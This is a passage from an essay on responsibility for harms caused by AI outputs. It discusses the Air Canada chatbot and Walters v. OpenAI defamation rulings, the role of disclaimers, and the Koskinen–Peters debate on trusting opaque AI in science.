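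Kiener's proposal is disputed even in the human driver's case. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Kiener also defines responsibility as owing an answer, not as deserving blame, so someone could accept his whole argument and still worry about a gap in blame. He recognises that having so many answerable people creates practical difficulties. Short explanations from a dozen people might still leave the tenant without a home.

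Laws and conventions can deal with this by settling in advance who must try to prevent a harm, who must explain it and who must pay for it, without finding that anyone deserves blame. Nickel makes a proposal of this kind, that law or convention should decide who answers for a machine's speech. Such rules leave one part of Matthias's worry unresolved. Brown notes that blaming a scapegoat is unfair even when it works, so if a developer had done everything it reasonably could, a court might justly make it compensate the tenant, but blaming the developer would still be wrong.

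### How courts have divided fault

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada refused his application for a partial refund. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the reply had linked to the page with the correct policy.

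Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). According to the passage of the decision quoted by Low (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

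The tribunal found that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, gives the damages as $650.88. The tribunal thus answered all three questions by clearing Moffatt, finding the airline negligent and refusing to treat the chatbot as a party that could be at fault. But Hedley (2024), who circulated the decision to other lawyers under the title *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that it came from a low-level body and analysed the problem rather superficially. The case was also easy in one respect, because the chatbot had misstated the airline's own policy, which the airline was better placed to know than anyone.

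Walters v. OpenAI concerned harm to someone who had never used ChatGPT. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked the chatbot to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary that falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

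In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, which *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". He knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen repeated warnings, and the version he used had no information from after the lawsuit began. He worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.
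- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An expert whom he did not try to rebut testified that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he could not recover any other kind.

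Walters had also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. She was right that it is not negligent to release something knowing it will sometimes be wrong, since every newspaper does that. But her reply leaves open how many errors a careful developer may tolerate. A further difficulty, noted on Eric Goldman's blog, is that a court that measures care by industry practice lets the industry's largest company largely set its own standard.

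The ruling also did little to settle who publishes an AI output. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that OpenAI had earlier asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that ChatGPT's output was not a publication, and that the court refused without explanation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a similar defamation claim might also fail in England, because the claimant must show serious harm to reputation, and a statement does little harm if its only reader disbelieves it. She expects the real test to come from false outputs that many people believe and repeat.

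Newer cases have gone less well for developers. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements that its AI tools produced about him. On 24 July 2026 Google lost a bid to end the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not find Google liable. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) describes Starbuck's theory of how to prove actual malice, in which a chatbot's output allegedly incriminated its own maker, as "sensational". If the theory relies on what the chatbot output about Google's knowledge or intentions, that output would need support from documents or witnesses, because a system that makes up accusations against Starbuck could also make them up against Google.

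A Munich court ruled in June 2026 that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, are Google's own words. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, and that Google is contesting the decision. Search companies can usually reply that they only point to what others have written, but the ruling denies Google that defence for text its own system composed, treating the developer as the speaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, thinks that if the decision stands, it could apply to every service that answers questions with AI. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) calls the ruling ground-breaking but notes that courts have so far decided relatively few such cases.

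### What a disclaimer changes

Chatbots commonly display a one-line warning that they may make mistakes. According to Eric Goldman's blog, there would be no point in bringing a defamation claim if such warnings were always enough to defeat it. Walters does not show that they are, because the judge also relied on Riehl's past experience with ChatGPT and on the fact that the lawsuit was too recent for the version he was using. Riehl had also received more than a one-line warning. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him.

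A general disclaimer gives a user some reason for caution, but it doesn't tell her which answers to check. Suppose the tenant asks 20 questions about her appeal and the chatbot gets 95% of such questions right. About one answer will be false, but all 20 will carry the same warning. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than three hours, and she might as well have done the research without the chatbot. A warning to check the date on her court order because deadlines vary would take seconds to follow. A tenant who ignored that warning would deserve much more blame than one who ignored the general disclaimer.

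Companies also advertise chatbots as a way to save time, so they can't reasonably expect users to verify everything. Warren and colleagues found that hardly any users check every reply, and a developer who knows this can foresee that most users will act on some unchecked answers. Tedone argues that as people come to rely on AI, courts may find it harder to hold that a reasonable user would not take its outputs as fact, even if there is a disclaimer.

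A company that prints a disclaimer can still be to blame when a user is careless, because blame is not a fixed amount that the disclaimer moves from one to the other. Boult (2024), in *Epistemic Complicity*, discusses the distinction between being directly responsible for a wrong and being indirectly responsible for someone else's. A company that trains its chatbot to sound certain and prints the warning in pale grey type may be indirectly responsible for the carelessness this encourages. The tenant is still at fault for ignoring the letter on her table, but her fault does not reduce the company's.

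A warning to the user can do little for anyone else. Walters never saw ChatGPT's disclaimers and never agreed to bear the risk of its errors. The disclaimers helped OpenAI because they made Riehl less likely to believe the accusation, and because the judge counted them among the efforts that showed OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. But if Riehl had believed the accusation and broadcast it, the disclaimers would not have reduced the harm to Walters's reputation.

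### Who answers for results in science

Scientists rely on one another's work in much the way that the tenant relies on her adviser, and many philosophers think this requires trust in people who can answer for what they did. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI breaks this arrangement. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Much research needs teams in which no member can check everything the others do. Members therefore have to trust one another not to be fraudulent or careless, and to make acceptable choices about which risks of error to run.
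2. Only someone capable of taking responsibility can be trusted in this sense.
3. A scientist may use an instrument she does not understand, provided that someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves her trust.
4. Nobody can fully understand how some AI systems reach their results, including the people who built them.
5. So nobody can take full responsibility for these systems, and scientists who depend on them have no one to trust.

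Koskinen accepts that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists actually justify using opaque systems, but she objects that it addresses only whether a system is reliable, not who is responsible for it. She also considers treating a scientist and their AI system as a single extended agent, for which the scientist takes responsibility. On one version of this idea, the scientist must be able to notice when the system goes wrong. A scientist would notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but could easily miss a less absurd mistake.

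Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that much AI-based science uses simpler models that people can understand. His main objection is to the link between the fourth step and the fifth. Taking responsibility for a system could mean fully understanding its inner workings, or it could mean designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks only the second, weaker demand is reasonable. Parents answer for the damage their three-year-old does, although a young child's brain is harder to understand than any AI system. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility even for their own conclusions. He adds that Koskinen's view risks excusing developers, who could point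 to the opacity of a system they chose to build and sell.

The example of the child gives Peters less support than he needs. Parents may have to pay for a window that their son breaks, but that doesn't mean they vouch for what he says about who broke it. A scientist who uses an AI result in her own work needs someone to vouch for it, not just someone willing to pay for damage. Peters's comparison with researchers is stronger. Science has never required them to explain what went on in their heads, only to follow methods and keep records that let others find their mistakes.

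Koskinen had already considered the comparison with human minds. She argues that a researcher can justify her claim publicly, however she came to think of it, whereas an opaque system's output may have no such justification. Peters replies that researchers often rationalise their conclusions after the fact, and that software can supply similar explanations for an opaque system's outputs. Even without that reply, Koskinen's contrast does not hold for every output. If a model suggests a protein's shape and a laboratory then measures it, or a model writes a proof and a proof checker accepts it, the justification is public and nobody has to answer for the model's inner workings. Koskinen agrees that there is no problem when scientists use AI only to find ideas and test them by other means. Her argument applies to results that nobody can check separately, such as a classifier's labels for a million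 images.

For those results, Peters relies on developers to test and monitor their systems and on independent auditors to check that they do. He concedes that these controls may not yet be as thorough as those scientists apply to one another. With good controls, people can answer for more than Koskinen allows. The designers of Matthias's cancer program could not have explained why it flagged one healthy woman's cells, but they could have explained why they preferred false alarms to missed cancers. Koskinen thinks colleagues must be able to trust choices like this one. The designers could also have vouched for the program's error rates, as long as the new patients resembled those in their tests.
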